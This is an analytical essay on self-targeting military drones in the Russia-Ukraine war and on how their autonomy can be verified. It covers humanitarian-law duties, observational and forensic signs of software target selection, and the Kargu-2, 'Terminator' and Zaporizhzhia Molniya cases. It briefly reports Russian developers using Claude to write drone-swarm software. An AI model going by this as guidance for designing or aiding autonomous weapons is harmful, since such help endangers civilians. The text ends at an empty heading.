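Ukrainian officials talk of keeping humans in the loop, but the country's position is less settled than that suggests. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, from August 2026, reports that Defence Ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages of "interception". It also reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for autonomous weapons. These can both be true if the ministry follows a working rule that has no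 basis in law or published doctrine. The word "interception" also makes it somewhat unclear whether the rule covers every attack drone or mainly those that chase other aircraft.

Ukrainians reportedly let drones pick their own targets in the 2024 "Terminator" test. But according to RT, Beskrestnov said publicly in September 2026 that Ukraine was not yet using such technology on a large scale. That month Lenta.ru reported a claim by Russian security sources that Ukraine's AI drones often fly deep into Russia without an operator's control. If true, this would show only that software navigates the drones, as it has on Ukraine's long-range drones for years.

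Mykhailo Fedorov, whom Zelensky dismissed as defence minister in July 2026, wants to go further. At the end of that month he said that victory depended on a technological lead and on replacing people with robots along the front as far as possible. He expected wars to become contests between autonomous drones run by AI, OBOZ.UA reported. In September he launched an "Army of Robots" initiative to pursue this (Farrell, 2026, *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative*). He had already left office, so neither his statements nor the initiative commits the government.

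Other governments also leave room for self-targeting weapons. The American directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily mean that a person approves each attack. Russia voted against UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. Israel has sold the radar-hunting Harpy drone for decades.

A crew can launch the Harpy without knowing where any target is. The weapon circles over a set area for up to two and a half hours, and if a hostile radar switches off before impact, the attack stops automatically. Sari places it at the cautious end of the range because the radar signal it homes on defines the target. Camera-based software can identify a target only by its appearance, which a civilian truck may share.

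### The case for letting software choose

Jamming is an argument for letting a drone pick its own target, because a pilot needs a working link to choose one and onboard software doesn't. Fibre-optic cable weakens this argument much more near the front than farther back. Molfar points out that without satellite communications or a chain of relays, the only rear targets an army can hit are those whose coordinates it already knows, such as a fuel depot. A self-targeting drone could also hunt a moving convoy.

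A drone that is immune to jamming may still fail to hit a useful target. The drones over Kyiv kept flying after Ukraine jammed them, and many then hit things of no obvious military value. Defenders can also use camouflage and decoys, which don't depend on disrupting radio signals.

A second argument is that autonomy protects crews. Drone pilots are valuable targets, and they are exposed while they fly from near the front. If software takes over at launch, they can leave at once. Remote piloting provides much of the same protection, since the V2U's mobile link could in principle let somebody fly it from another city. With either method, somebody still has to carry the drone to a launch site.

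Scale is probably the greatest attraction for a country short of soldiers, since one crew could launch drones as fast as it could set them up. But unless the drones coordinate, several may choose the same target. If ten drones each pick one of ten trucks at random, and all of them hit, they will destroy only six or seven trucks on average. To do better, they need to share information, which usually means using a radio link again, though only a short one between drones. Developers are working on such coordination. Militarnyi's *Russians Used Claude to Develop Software for Drone Swarms* (2026) reports that the American company Anthropic identified Russian developers who had used its AI model, Claude, to write software for a swarm of attack drones.

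Replacing artillery with guided drones could also spare people near the target. An army without precise weapons may use artillery instead, and an unguided shell can miss by 100 metres or more at long range, while a guided drone may land within a metre or two of the object it follows. This is a good humanitarian argument for terminal guidance, but it supports self-targeting only where a pilot can't choose the target, because a guided drone would be just as accurate if a pilot chose. Precision also makes choosing the wrong target worse, because a drone aimed at the wrong car will probably hit it when a shell would probably have missed.

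### The case against

The most immediate objection to letting a drone pick its own target is that a detector can easily mistake a civilian truck for a military one. Defenders can reply that people also misidentify targets, and sometimes attack civilians on purpose. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human-in-the-loop idea was "a nonsensical argument", because operators face constant pressure to defer to the machine. He has a point about pilots who only confirm what software proposes, but his argument applies much less to a pilot who has watched a vehicle for ten minutes. The pressure he describes is also as much a reason to give operators more time and information as it is to remove them.

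Accountability is harder to assess. The argument against self-targeting drones is that punishment requires somebody who intended the harm or should have foreseen it. One company trains the detector, another builds the drone, an officer sets the area and a soldier launches it. If the software does something none of them expected, perhaps nobody is to blame. Under a June 2026 draft from the UN talks, people and states remain responsible, since "responsibility cannot be transferred to machines". That works well for a reckless officer who sends a truck-hunting drone over a busy civilian road, but less well for one who relied in good faith on a test result that turned out not to apply to that week's weather.

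Drones that pick their own targets could escalate a war through competition or misunderstanding. If Russia's drones can attack through jamming, Ukraine has a reason to build the same. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that such incentives will end human targeting completely. Misunderstanding could arise from a strike like the one on 2 December. A drone hit a car park beside Kyiv's opera house and damaged the German embassy opposite, and Germany summoned the Russian ambassador. If software chose the car park, an accident could look like a deliberate attack on a diplomatic building, and if a person chose it, Russia could blame the software. No self-targeting drone is known to have widened a war, so these risks remain hypothetical.

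### Who verifies the target, and when?

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. Sari divides this duty into four parts: gathering information about the object, judging how reliable that information is, deciding whether the object can legally be attacked, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one already assessed. Sari calls the last part "individuation".

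When a pilot attacks a tank that a reconnaissance drone has found, people can do all four. With a self-targeting drone, people settle in advance that tanks are lawful targets and how sure the software must be. The drone gathers some of the information, judges it against the threshold and individuates the target. Sari's argument about timing then runs as follows:

1. The duty applies to the particular object attacked, and not just to its class. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not show that the thing in the picture is a rocket launcher.
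2. When the crew launches a self-targeting drone, no particular object has yet been chosen.
3. The crew therefore can't complete the verification at launch, and part of the duty remains to be carried out during the flight.

The ICRC disagrees, arguing that only people may decide whether an attack is lawful. Since nobody intervenes after launch, users must make that judgement beforehand for every strike that could occur in the area while the weapon is active. The ICRC therefore wants tight limits on targets, areas and durations.

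Sari replies that the ICRC's position is inconsistent. If people must make every legal judgement, and the last of these can't be made until after launch, then every autonomous weapon is unlawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC doesn't. Sari would drop the rule that only people may make legal judgements, and allow software to do any part of the verification that it can do well enough.

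The ICRC has a possible answer. Suppose a crew has good evidence that every vehicle in a small area will be military for the next ten minutes. It hasn't seen the vehicle that the drone will hit, but it knows that the vehicle will be military, which is what verification is meant to establish. Sari could still insist that the drone confirm it is looking at a vehicle. The two positions would then be close in practice, and both would rule out a long search with a weak detector over an area that has both military and civilian vehicles.

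Countries differ on how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Norway's manual requires that the target be more likely lawful than not, while France's standard is "reasonable certainty". The earlier detector, which classified 75 per cent of trucks correctly, would meet Norway's standard at the front, where few of the trucks it labelled military were civilian. It would fail that standard on the road in the rear, where three in four of the trucks it labelled military were civilian.

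Sari's view also limits when a drone may pick its own target. If a person could feasibly check the target and would do so more reliably than the drone, the duty to do everything feasible requires that check, other things being equal. A crew with a working video link to a V2U could not ignore the link just because the drone can pick a target without them. Sari accepts, however, that the delay might sometimes lose so much military advantage that the check is no longer feasible.

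The law also forbids attacks in which the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain, and nobody can weigh the two properly without knowing which object the drone will hit and who is nearby. Sari sees three options: the drone can send its pictures back to a person, the software can do the weighing itself, or the drone can break off the attack whenever it detects a possible risk to civilians. Jamming may block the pictures, and few experts think software can do the weighing. Breaking off is easier for the software, but it still depends on detecting the people near the target.

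### Two borderline cases

Suppose a person sends a drone to an oil refinery, and software picks the distillation column as the aim point. The June UN draft does not describe a weapon as autonomous when people determine "the specific target or group of targets". The refinery seems to qualify as a specific target, and the software only decides where to hit it. Sari takes the same view of homing weapons that refine their point of impact.

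Suppose the site is an airfield instead of a refinery, with 30 parked aircraft, some of them civilian. A person still chooses the site, but software chooses which aircraft to attack, and each one could be a lawful or unlawful target. This drone is self-targeting, even if the whole airfield is called "the target". Additional Protocol I similarly forbids bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as one.

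In the other case, a person draws a square on the map and tells the drone to attack every vehicle inside it. The software decides which shapes count as vehicles and, on a drone with one warhead, which of them to hit. It makes these decisions even if one argues that it selects nothing, because it has no alternatives to choose between, or that the person has determined a "group of targets", namely everything in the square.

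A practical test in both cases is whether the person could have listed the possible targets before launch. Someone who has watched three tanks enter a wood can list them, even without knowing which one the drone will reach first. But a person who has only drawn a square on a map can give only a rule for what to attack inside it, and that rule also covers an ambulance that drives in five minutes later.

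## What can be told from watching a drone attack?

Someone watching a drone dive onto a truck can't see whether the drone's crew marked that truck or only gave the software a search area and a list of targets. An observer can see how the drone flies, film what it hits and, with a suitable receiver, listen for its radio link. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, argues that such observations could help show whether an army is using autonomous weapons. He proposes looking at how fast drones react, how many fly at once and whether they adapt to events. But each of these signs can also appear when a person picks the target, as can others that officials have relied on in Ukraine.

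### No radio signal

An ordinary FPV drone transmits video to its pilot, so a nearby receiver should pick up a signal. If it doesn't, perhaps nobody is watching through the drone's camera.

A drone is also radio-silent if it flies to fixed coordinates and needs no link, or if its pilot has marked a target and then lost contact. Near the front, the most likely explanation for the silence is often a fibre-optic cable. Radio reconnaissance can't detect a drone on such a cable, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones fly 50 km on fiber optic cable*, yet its pilot may have an unusually good view of the target.

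The cable can show whether a person was flying the drone. CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia’s Battlefields* notes that it can reveal the crew's position, so an investigator who follows it may find a pilot at the other end. However, the investigator has to find the right cable, which is harder where earlier attacks have left others on the ground.

Analysts can also recognize fibre-optic drones in the videos that armies publish, because interference doesn't blur the picture, as a researcher explained in RUSI's *Ukraine war* (2024). But a drone without a link sends back no video, so published strike videos will leave out most attacks by such drones.

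A receiver can also miss a link that exists. Russia's V2U drone can use mobile-phone networks, and its transmissions might be hard to distinguish from those of ordinary phones. Finding a link doesn't prove that a pilot chose the target, because the software may have chosen it while a supervisor watched the video.

### Reactions faster than a person's

People need about a quarter of a second to respond to something that appears suddenly, and the delay on a pilot's radio link can add two or three seconds. A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers at least 50 metres in that time. If a truck swerves and the drone follows within half a second, or about 12 metres of flight, a pilot with such a delay can't be steering. Ordinary video, at 25 frames per second, can show the difference.

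But this indicates only that software is steering, and a tracker can steer once a pilot has marked the truck. A pilot connected by fibre-optic cable, which adds almost no delay, might also react in half a second.

To learn whether the pilot or the software chose the truck, an observer would need to measure the time between the truck's appearance in the drone's camera and the drone's turn toward it. It is hard to know from the ground when the truck came into view. The reaction time is also weak evidence, because a pilot can react quickly if a reconnaissance drone has already seen the truck coming, and an engineer can make the software wait for several clear frames before it attacks.

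Some fast reactions don't involve the camera. In October 2025 the Institute for the Study of War reported that Russian developers were fitting drones with radio detectors as a defence against interceptors. Such a detector could make a drone turn sharply even if it is otherwise flying to fixed coordinates.

### More drones than pilots could fly

Kallenborn points out that when hundreds of drones attack together, each is unlikely to have its own operator. He also gives the main alternative, that people programmed the routes in advance. Another is a system such as Sine Engineering's Pasika, which keeps dozens of drones waiting for one pilot. A large number of drones in the air is good evidence that software is navigating, but not that it is choosing targets.

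Adaptation would be more informative. Suppose 20 drones dive on 20 moving vehicles within a few seconds, and no two pick the same one. Preset coordinates can't explain that, and one pilot could hardly mark so many targets in time. But 20 pilots could do it if they divided up the vehicles beforehand, and an observer can't count pilots in cellars many kilometres away.

### Steady flight under jamming

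A drone that keeps flying through jamming doesn't depend, at that moment, on whatever signal the jammer blocks. It may be controlled through a cable, using cruise control, or following a target that a pilot marked earlier. It may also be navigating by camera, as the Tomahawk missile did, though the Tomahawk didn't choose its own target. Or the jammer may be on the wrong frequency.

*Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports that drones kept hitting Kyiv on 2 December 2026 although Ukraine was jamming both satellite navigation and radio control. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser, concluded from this that the drones were guiding themselves. He also cited the pattern of hits, telling readers that "you see this from the events of the day", as translated in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t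 Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*.

This argument by elimination works only if the jamming reached every drone and nothing else could have scattered the hits. A drone that loses satellite signals can continue toward its coordinates using motion sensors and drift off course. Vlasti.net, summarizing the Financial Times, says a drone had struck a building of Ukraine's security service, 300 metres from the opera house, in September. The drone that hit the car park beside the opera house could have been aimed at that building and missed, without its software choosing a target. Interceptions also scatter the damage. Falling debris from one probably caused the recent damage to the British ambassador's residence.

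After several embassies in Kyiv were damaged within a few weeks, Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Zelensky's office, accused Russia of openly targeting diplomatic missions. Another of the president's officials described the strikes on the city as nearly random. They could both be right about different drones, but a map of the hits can't show which ones were deliberate.

### A late change of course

When Russia's Shahed-type drones flew to fixed coordinates, a late turn to chase a moving vehicle would have been good evidence of new software. It is much weaker evidence now, because a pilot could be making the turn. In the same October 2025 assessment, the Institute for the Study of War reported that Russian forces were pursuing moving targets with Shahed drones and the cheaper Gerbera, using cameras and radio control.

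A late turn can also be a mistake or a correction. The Lancet that swerved into a pile of debris in January 2024 had probably lost the vehicle it was following. A drone that navigates by camera may turn when it gets a better estimate of its position. A damaged wing may also make a drone turn.

### Libya, 2020

The most famous claim that a drone chose its own target comes from the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), a 548-page document on violations of the arms embargo and other sanctions. The claim doesn't rest on a published observation of an attack. The report discusses the drone, a loitering munition called the Kargu-2 made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, in a few sentences of a section on how foreign weapons changed the war.

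According to the panel, the internationally recognized government in Tripoli went on the offensive in March 2020 with Turkish support. The panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating troops loyal to the rival commander Khalifa Haftar "were subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and by other loitering munitions. It said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets" without needing a data link to an operator.

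The sentence uses "or", so it would be true even if the unmanned combat aircraft had done all the hunting. Those aircraft were larger armed drones such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, which crews fly by remote control.

Saying that the weapons in Libya "were programmed" to attack without a link is a stronger claim than saying that the Kargu-2 could do so, because it describes how someone had set them up. But the panel gave no evidence specifically for this claim. A single footnote for the whole section lists confidential military sources, UN mission reporting, two research institute papers, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary, so readers can't tell which of these supports the claim about programming.

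The panel also didn't describe any particular Kargu-2 attack or give a place, victim or number of strikes. The only date it linked to the weapon is 27 May 2020, when it identified the Kargu-2 as a transfer that broke the embargo. March 2020, the date usually given for the attack, is when the offensive began.

The same document contains much better evidence about another strike, the attack on a military academy in Tripoli on 4 January 2020. The panel reproduced a technical report by Libyan military engineers, who had collected fragments and identified a Chinese-made, laser-guided missile fired by a drone. They also listed dead and injured students. The passage on the Kargu-2 includes no comparable evidence.

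Later accounts added casualties. In a 2021 article reprinted in the ICRC's online casebook, the technology news site The Verge took the panel to be saying that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones. In the panel's report, those words follow a sentence about the Pantsir, an air-defence system, and the panel added that "these" suffered casualties even when used "in a passive electro-optical role". That is a way of operating an air-defence system, so "casualties" most naturally refers to Pantsirs rather than people. The Verge did notice that the panel had not said outright that an autonomous drone killed anyone. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), by the law professor Hitoshi Nasu, makes the same point.

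Turkey denied the claim. Ismail Demir, then head of its defence procurement agency, accepted that "technologically, we can put this capability on the field", according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. But he said that Turkish forces never engaged a target they had not fully identified, and that people also controlled navigation toward the target. In Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021), unnamed Turkish military sources confirmed that Kargu-2s had been used in Libya several times. Their account differed slightly from Demir's, in that they said the drones flew to the target area autonomously and operators on the ground then decided on the strikes.

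These versions differ on navigation, but in each one a person chose the target. In an interview with Nikkei Asia, reported by EurAsian Times, STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack until the end. Cancelling requires a working link, so his description doesn't fit the mode the panel described. Either the panel was wrong about how the drones were set, or he was describing a different mode. The denials come from people with an obvious interest in the answer, and STM (2026) has since advertised the "fully autonomous destruction of targets" by 20 Kargus at a military exercise.

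A soldier in one of Haftar's convoys could not have told whether a pilot was flying the small quadcopter diving at him, a tracker was following his truck, or the software had picked him out, because the dive would have looked the same in each case.

Nasu thinks the search for a first victim is misguided. In his view, a commander who sends such a drone only where there are no civilians can comply with the law whether or not anyone supervises it. But he also asks whether a drone hunting retreating troops could recognize someone who was wounded or trying to surrender. The answer depends on what the pilot saw and did, or on what the software could detect if there was no pilot, so it still matters which of them picked the target.

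### The 2024 "Terminator" test

In the Ukrainian case, by contrast, the people who launched the drones have described how they were set, but nobody watched the strikes. On 10 June 2026 New Scientist published an account by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) reports that ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 kilometres toward an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in about ten minutes. They then switched to "Terminator mode", in which their software looked for targets and attacked them.

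Kokhanovskyy said that the crew had no link to the drones in this mode and that "you cannot see the video". No footage shows the strikes. After the attack, pilots flew other drones over the area to see what had happened. They found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", and concluded that the ten drones had hit them.

If his account of the settings is true, no person could have picked the individual targets, because nobody had a picture of them. A bystander could not have established this, but could have seen whether a drone hit the truck, which the crew had to work out later.

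Their conclusion is plausible but not certain. Soldiers near Chasiv Yar also died from shells, mines and piloted drones. Pictures of the area from just before the test would help exclude those causes, but the published accounts mention none. They also don't explain what happened to all ten drones. If one drone hit each soldier and one hit the truck, the other seven or so may have hit the same targets, missed, crashed or found nothing. Nor can anyone use a later flight to check Kokhanovskyy's statement that "everything it sees will be killed", because a soldier the software overlooked could have walked away.

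All of this comes from one man. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and dates it to around mid-2024. SOFX places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, although Russia was the side attacking around Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. The details have also become more specific as the story was retold. "A couple of soldiers" became "two Russian soldiers" in Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), published two days after the original report.

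Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest, and told New Scientist that he would love to work without the Ukrainian rule that requires a person to verify targets. But he also said that the test was never repeated on a larger scale, which does little to promote the technology. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) mentions an academic who concluded that keeping people in the loop must have proved more effective, but the verification rule could equally well explain why there was no larger test.

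Tom's Hardware calls the interview the most compelling evidence yet that people have died at the sole discretion of an AI. That may be right, at least compared with the passage on Libya. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports physical evidence from a later case, in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, where an Nvidia computer was recovered, but that isn't an observation of the target being chosen either. Small Wars Journal points out that drones without a link leave few operator logs or video feeds, so their attacks are hard to verify and easy to deny.

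### How much a missing radio link proves

A sign can be common among self-targeting drones and still be weak evidence, if it is also fairly common among the much larger number of other drones. An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that one attack drone in ten on some stretch of front is self-targeting. An observer's receiver finds no radio link for 90 per cent of those, since the other 10 per cent send video to a supervisor. It also finds no link for 20 per cent of the remaining drones, which are on cables, flying to fixed coordinates, or using links that the receiver misses. Out of 1,000 drones, the observer would get these results:

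| | Self-targeting | Other drones | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link found | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Link found | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 270 silent drones, 90 are self-targeting. Finding no link therefore raises the chance that a drone is self-targeting from one in ten to one in three, so it is still twice as likely not to be. Finding a link is more informative, because it lowers the chance to 10 in 730, or about 1.4 per cent.

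The 20 per cent figure is invented but plausible. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) reports that fibre-optic drones make up no more than 15 per cent of all drones along the front, though the share varies sharply between sectors. In a sector where 60 per cent of the other drones were silent, the same observation would raise the chance only to one in seven.

The assumed share of self-targeting drones matters even more. If one drone in 100 were self-targeting, which is probably closer to the truth on most of the front, only about 4 per cent of silent drones would be self-targeting. No outsider knows the real share, so people who agree on what the receiver found can reasonably disagree about whether the drone was self-targeting.

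A second sign may not help if it largely follows from the first. Suppose the observer also sees the drone fly steadily through radio jamming, and assumes that 90 per cent of self-targeting drones do this but only 20 per cent of others. If the two signs were independent, the second would raise the chance that the drone is self-targeting from one in three to 69 per cent. But a drone with no radio link will almost always fly steadily through radio jamming, whoever picked its target, so the chance stays at about one in three.

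Ruling out one of the other explanations would be better. Suppose 135 of the 180 silent drones in the "other" column are on cables, and a search would always find the cable. If the observer searches and finds no cable, 90 self-targeting drones and 45 others remain, so the chance that the drone is self-targeting rises to two in three.

### What an observer can rule out

Some behaviour nearly rules out self-targeting, though hardly anything visible from outside does so completely. If a drone dives into the empty spot where a truck stood ten minutes earlier, it was almost certainly flying to fixed coordinates, because a detector would have had nothing to find there. If it heads straight for a vehicle that its camera couldn't have seen, perhaps behind a building, the vehicle's location must have come from another source, probably a person but possibly software on another drone.

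A drone that crashes when radio jamming starts evidently needed its link, so it was not attacking with the human out of the loop. It could still have been choosing targets under human supervision, programmed to crash if the supervisor lost contact.

| Observation | Does software steer or navigate? | Did software pick the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Hits the empty place where a truck had been | Probably | Almost ruled out |
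| Heads for a vehicle its camera couldn't see | Unclear | Unlikely, at least on board |
| Falls when radio jamming starts | Not without a link | Less likely, and only under supervision |
| Has no radio link | More likely | Somewhat more likely |
| Flies steadily through jamming | More likely | Little added if the link is already missing |
| Follows a swerving truck within half a second | Almost certainly, unless on a cable | No indication |
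| Flies with hundreds of others | Almost certainly | No indication |
| Attacks with others, each hitting a different moving vehicle | Probably | More likely, unless there are many pilots |
| Turns late in its flight | Unclear | No indication |
| Belongs to a group whose hits look random | Unclear | No indication |

A defender could learn more by experimenting. Kallenborn suggests watching how drones respond to events, and an army under attack can create some of those events itself. It could put out painted boards that its own detectors label as trucks but that a pilot with a good video feed would recognize as boards. If drones kept diving on the boards and ignoring well-camouflaged trucks nearby, it would be more likely that software was choosing the targets than that pilots were. Tired pilots with poor video could also attack the boards a few times, so the army would need to see many such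 attacks. It would then learn how a type of drone usually behaves rather than who chose the target in any one strike.

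## What can be learned from a captured or crashed drone?

Investigators can learn some things from wreckage that an observer can't, most importantly whether the drone had any means of receiving a pilot's commands. Drone forensics is the examination of a recovered drone, including its parts and any surviving data and software on its chips. *Sherlock Drone*, an article by Kallenborn and Plichta in the RUSI Journal, describes it as an important new method for law enforcement and for national and global security.

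Much of the published work on drone forensics concerns crime. *Insights to the Forensic Investigation of a Custom Built UAV* (2023), from the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur, lists drug deliveries and snooping among the reasons for such work, and calls the field "relatively unexplored". INTERPOL has written a framework for first responders and digital forensics staff who deal with drone incidents. *Drone Forensics*, published by JAPCC, a NATO-accredited air power centre, warns that custom-built and heavily modified drones are harder to examine, and that analysts need the remote controller and any connected phone as well as the drone. Military investigators rarely have the controller or phone, because the attackers keep them.

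### Airframe and antennas

The airframe identifies the type of drone and sets limits on its range and payload. The antennas matter more for determining who chose the target, because a drone that a pilot flies by radio needs at least one to receive commands and send back video.

An explosion can tear an antenna off, so investigators also look for its connector, cable and mounting point. Several wrecks provide much better evidence than one, and a single intact dud is better still. If a blast removes every trace of an antenna half the time, there is only a 1 in 32 chance that five wrecked drones would all show no trace of the antennas they had.

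A drone without an antenna may still have had a pilot, who controlled it through a fibre-optic cable. NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) reports that in November Russian forces stepped up their use of cable-controlled Molniyas. The Molniya is a cheap, winged attack drone that Russia builds in large numbers, and the cable version has a range of up to 30 kilometres. It carries a spool of fibre that would be hard to miss in an intact wreck. If investigators find neither an antenna nor a spool, the drone almost certainly had no pilot after launch, but it could still have been flying to fixed coordinates.

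Finding an antenna on a drone doesn't establish that a person chose the target, because software may still have done so. The V2U, for example, can reportedly choose its own targets even though it has a mobile-network link.

### The processor

The markings on a computer board usually include its model and sometimes its date of manufacture. An investigator can use these details to work out what software the board could run, but not which of it the board actually ran.

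Nobody can tell from a V2U's board whether the software or a person picked the target on a given flight. According to New York Times reporting summarized by DroneXL, Russia tested self-targeting on the V2U for several months, but on some flights a person picked the target and the software steered only the last stretch.

The DIU's description of the Jetson in a camera-equipped Shahed also leaves open whether a person chose the target. According to Ukrinform's *New deadly Shaheds now fitted with camera, AI*, the module was meant to compare camera pictures with stored models for "additional guidance or automatic target selection". If it provided only additional guidance, a person could still have chosen the target.

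### Stored images and logs

Kallenborn writes that investigators may recover data including flight logs, altitude data, images and video. Stored pictures of the ground indicate that the drone could navigate by camera. Investigators can also match these pictures to a map to see roughly where the crew sent the drone.

A good log would be better evidence of the drone's autonomy than everything else in the wreck. Suppose it recorded that the detector found a tank with a score of 0.81, that the drone began its dive 0.4 seconds later, and that no command arrived in between. That would be close to proof that software chose the target in that attack.

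Attack drones may well keep no such log. Developers of a reusable drone want one because they can read it after landing. A one-way drone's log ends up with the enemy, so its designers have little reason to record one unless the drone can transmit it home first. Even if a drone keeps a log, some types of memory lose their contents when the power fails, at the latest on impact.

### The program and the trained model

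The program contains the rules that turn a detection into an action. An analyst who can read it can learn whether the software waits for a person's approval, what detection score it requires, and what it does if the radio link fails. This may take weeks of reverse engineering, because drones usually carry programs as machine instructions rather than source code.

Investigators can't read a trained model in this way, but they can often read its list of object classes, and they can test the rest. They can copy the model to another board of the same kind, show it pictures of trucks, tractors and fuel tanks, and see which ones it labels. They could also film the approach to a real site and run the footage through the software. This would show what the drone would probably have done, which may differ from what it did.

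A list of target classes alone doesn't prove that a drone was self-targeting, because software that only draws boxes for a pilot needs the same list. The list is much stronger evidence in a drone with no link, where no pilot could have seen the boxes. In the earlier invented example, 90 self-targeting drones and 45 others had neither a radio link nor a cable. If investigators recovered all 135 and found target classes in all 90 self-targeting drones but only 9 of the others, a drone with target classes would have a ten in eleven chance of being self-targeting, up from two in three.

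| What investigators find | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna and no cable spool | Nobody piloted the drone after launch | Whether it chose a target or flew to coordinates |
| An edge computer | It could have run a detector | Whether it did |
| Stored pictures of the ground | It could navigate by camera, and its likely route | Who picked the target |
| A list of target classes | What developers trained the model to find | Whether a find led to an attack |
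| Readable attack code | What the drone would do after a detection | Whether it did so this time |
| A log of detections and commands | What the software did in this attack | Very little, if the log is genuine |

### The Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia

Investigators had most of these kinds of evidence in one case. Ukrainian officials say Russia began testing AI-guided Molniya drones in May 2026 in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine about 14 kilometres from the front.

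In late June, Ukrainian units shot down some of Russia's AI-equipped Molniya drones for the first time. sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) reports that the Russians typically launched up to ten, at various times of day, and that preliminary data linked the launches to Russia's 50th Unmanned Systems Brigade.

On 1 July Serhii Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian defence technology adviser, described a Molniya with no control antenna that had attacked a Ukrainian facility. It carried only a camera and a computer, he said in a post reported by InternetUA's *Це поганий знак* (2026) ("It's a bad sign"), and he had seen the same arrangement in the V2U. He expected Russian drones in general to move toward full autonomy in navigation, search and attack. Two days later, 24 Канал reported his warning that Russia was using the autonomous Molniyas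 on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia and that drone detectors did not work against them.

On 6 July about six Molniyas flew toward the city, and Ukrainian air defence officials picked up no radio transmissions from any of them. The crew had sent one toward a petrol station, but it failed to get around a nearby apartment building, hit a wall and exploded close to people sheltering there. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

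The attacks continued. The acting mayor, Regina Kharchenko, told CNN that Russian drones had hit petrol stations in the city 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July, killing four people, presumably including the three who died on 6 July. It is unclear how many of the 54 strikes involved image software. According to DroneXL, local air defence officials said they did not know why the tests had concentrated on petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, believes the Russians are trying to find and fix the drone system's mistakes.

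The New York Times published the investigators' findings on 24 August, and Meduza, an independent Russian news site, gives the fullest summary. Investigators found that the Molniyas had cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. The unencrypted memory held terrain images for navigation and code that showed what kinds of object developers had trained the drone to recognize and attack. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports that these objects included petrol station equipment.

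### Who saw the evidence

Ukrainian drone specialists, military officials and forensic investigators examined the wreckage. Some of the Molniyas had failed to explode and were largely intact. Officials showed Times reporters the wreckage of two, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia module inside each. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article.

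The reporters then sent their photographs to Nvidia, which confirmed that the boards were Jetson Orins, according to The Insider. Nvidia couldn't tell from a photograph where the boards had been found or what software was on them. The description of the code comes from Ukrainian officials.

Accounts also differ on which drone's memory the investigators read. Meduza refers to the computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* refers to modules from this attack and from intact test drones. The group had about six drones, so the modules from "this attack" could have come from another drone launched at the same time. Code from that drone would still be good evidence of how the crew had set up the others, though weaker than code from the drone that hit the wall.

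That code matters because the rest of the evidence has another explanation. A drone flying to preset coordinates could use a Jetson to navigate by camera, although DroneXL argues that it would have no use for one. A Molniya with no antenna, a Jetson and stored pictures of the ground could fly to the coordinates of a petrol station and dive without recognizing any objects. Only the target classes and the code that used them show that the drone was meant to do more, and no independent examiner is known to have checked them.

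There are still reasons to believe the Ukrainian account. Beskrestnov described the design five days before the deaths, so nobody invented it to explain them. Russian commentators haven't dismissed the idea either. In September the military commentator Alexei Leonkov told Lenta.ru that artificial intelligence helps Molniyas operate effectively, although he isn't a Russian official and has reasons to praise Russian weapons.

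There is less evidence of what the software did on 6 July. The drone hit a building before it reached the petrol station, and the published findings describe maps and code rather than a log of detections. Ukrainian specialists say only that the software's likely choice of target was the propane tanks. It may already have picked a tank when the drone crashed, or it may still have been navigating. The findings are therefore better evidence that the crew launched a drone set to choose its own aim point than that the drone had chosen one.

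### Was it "fully autonomous"?

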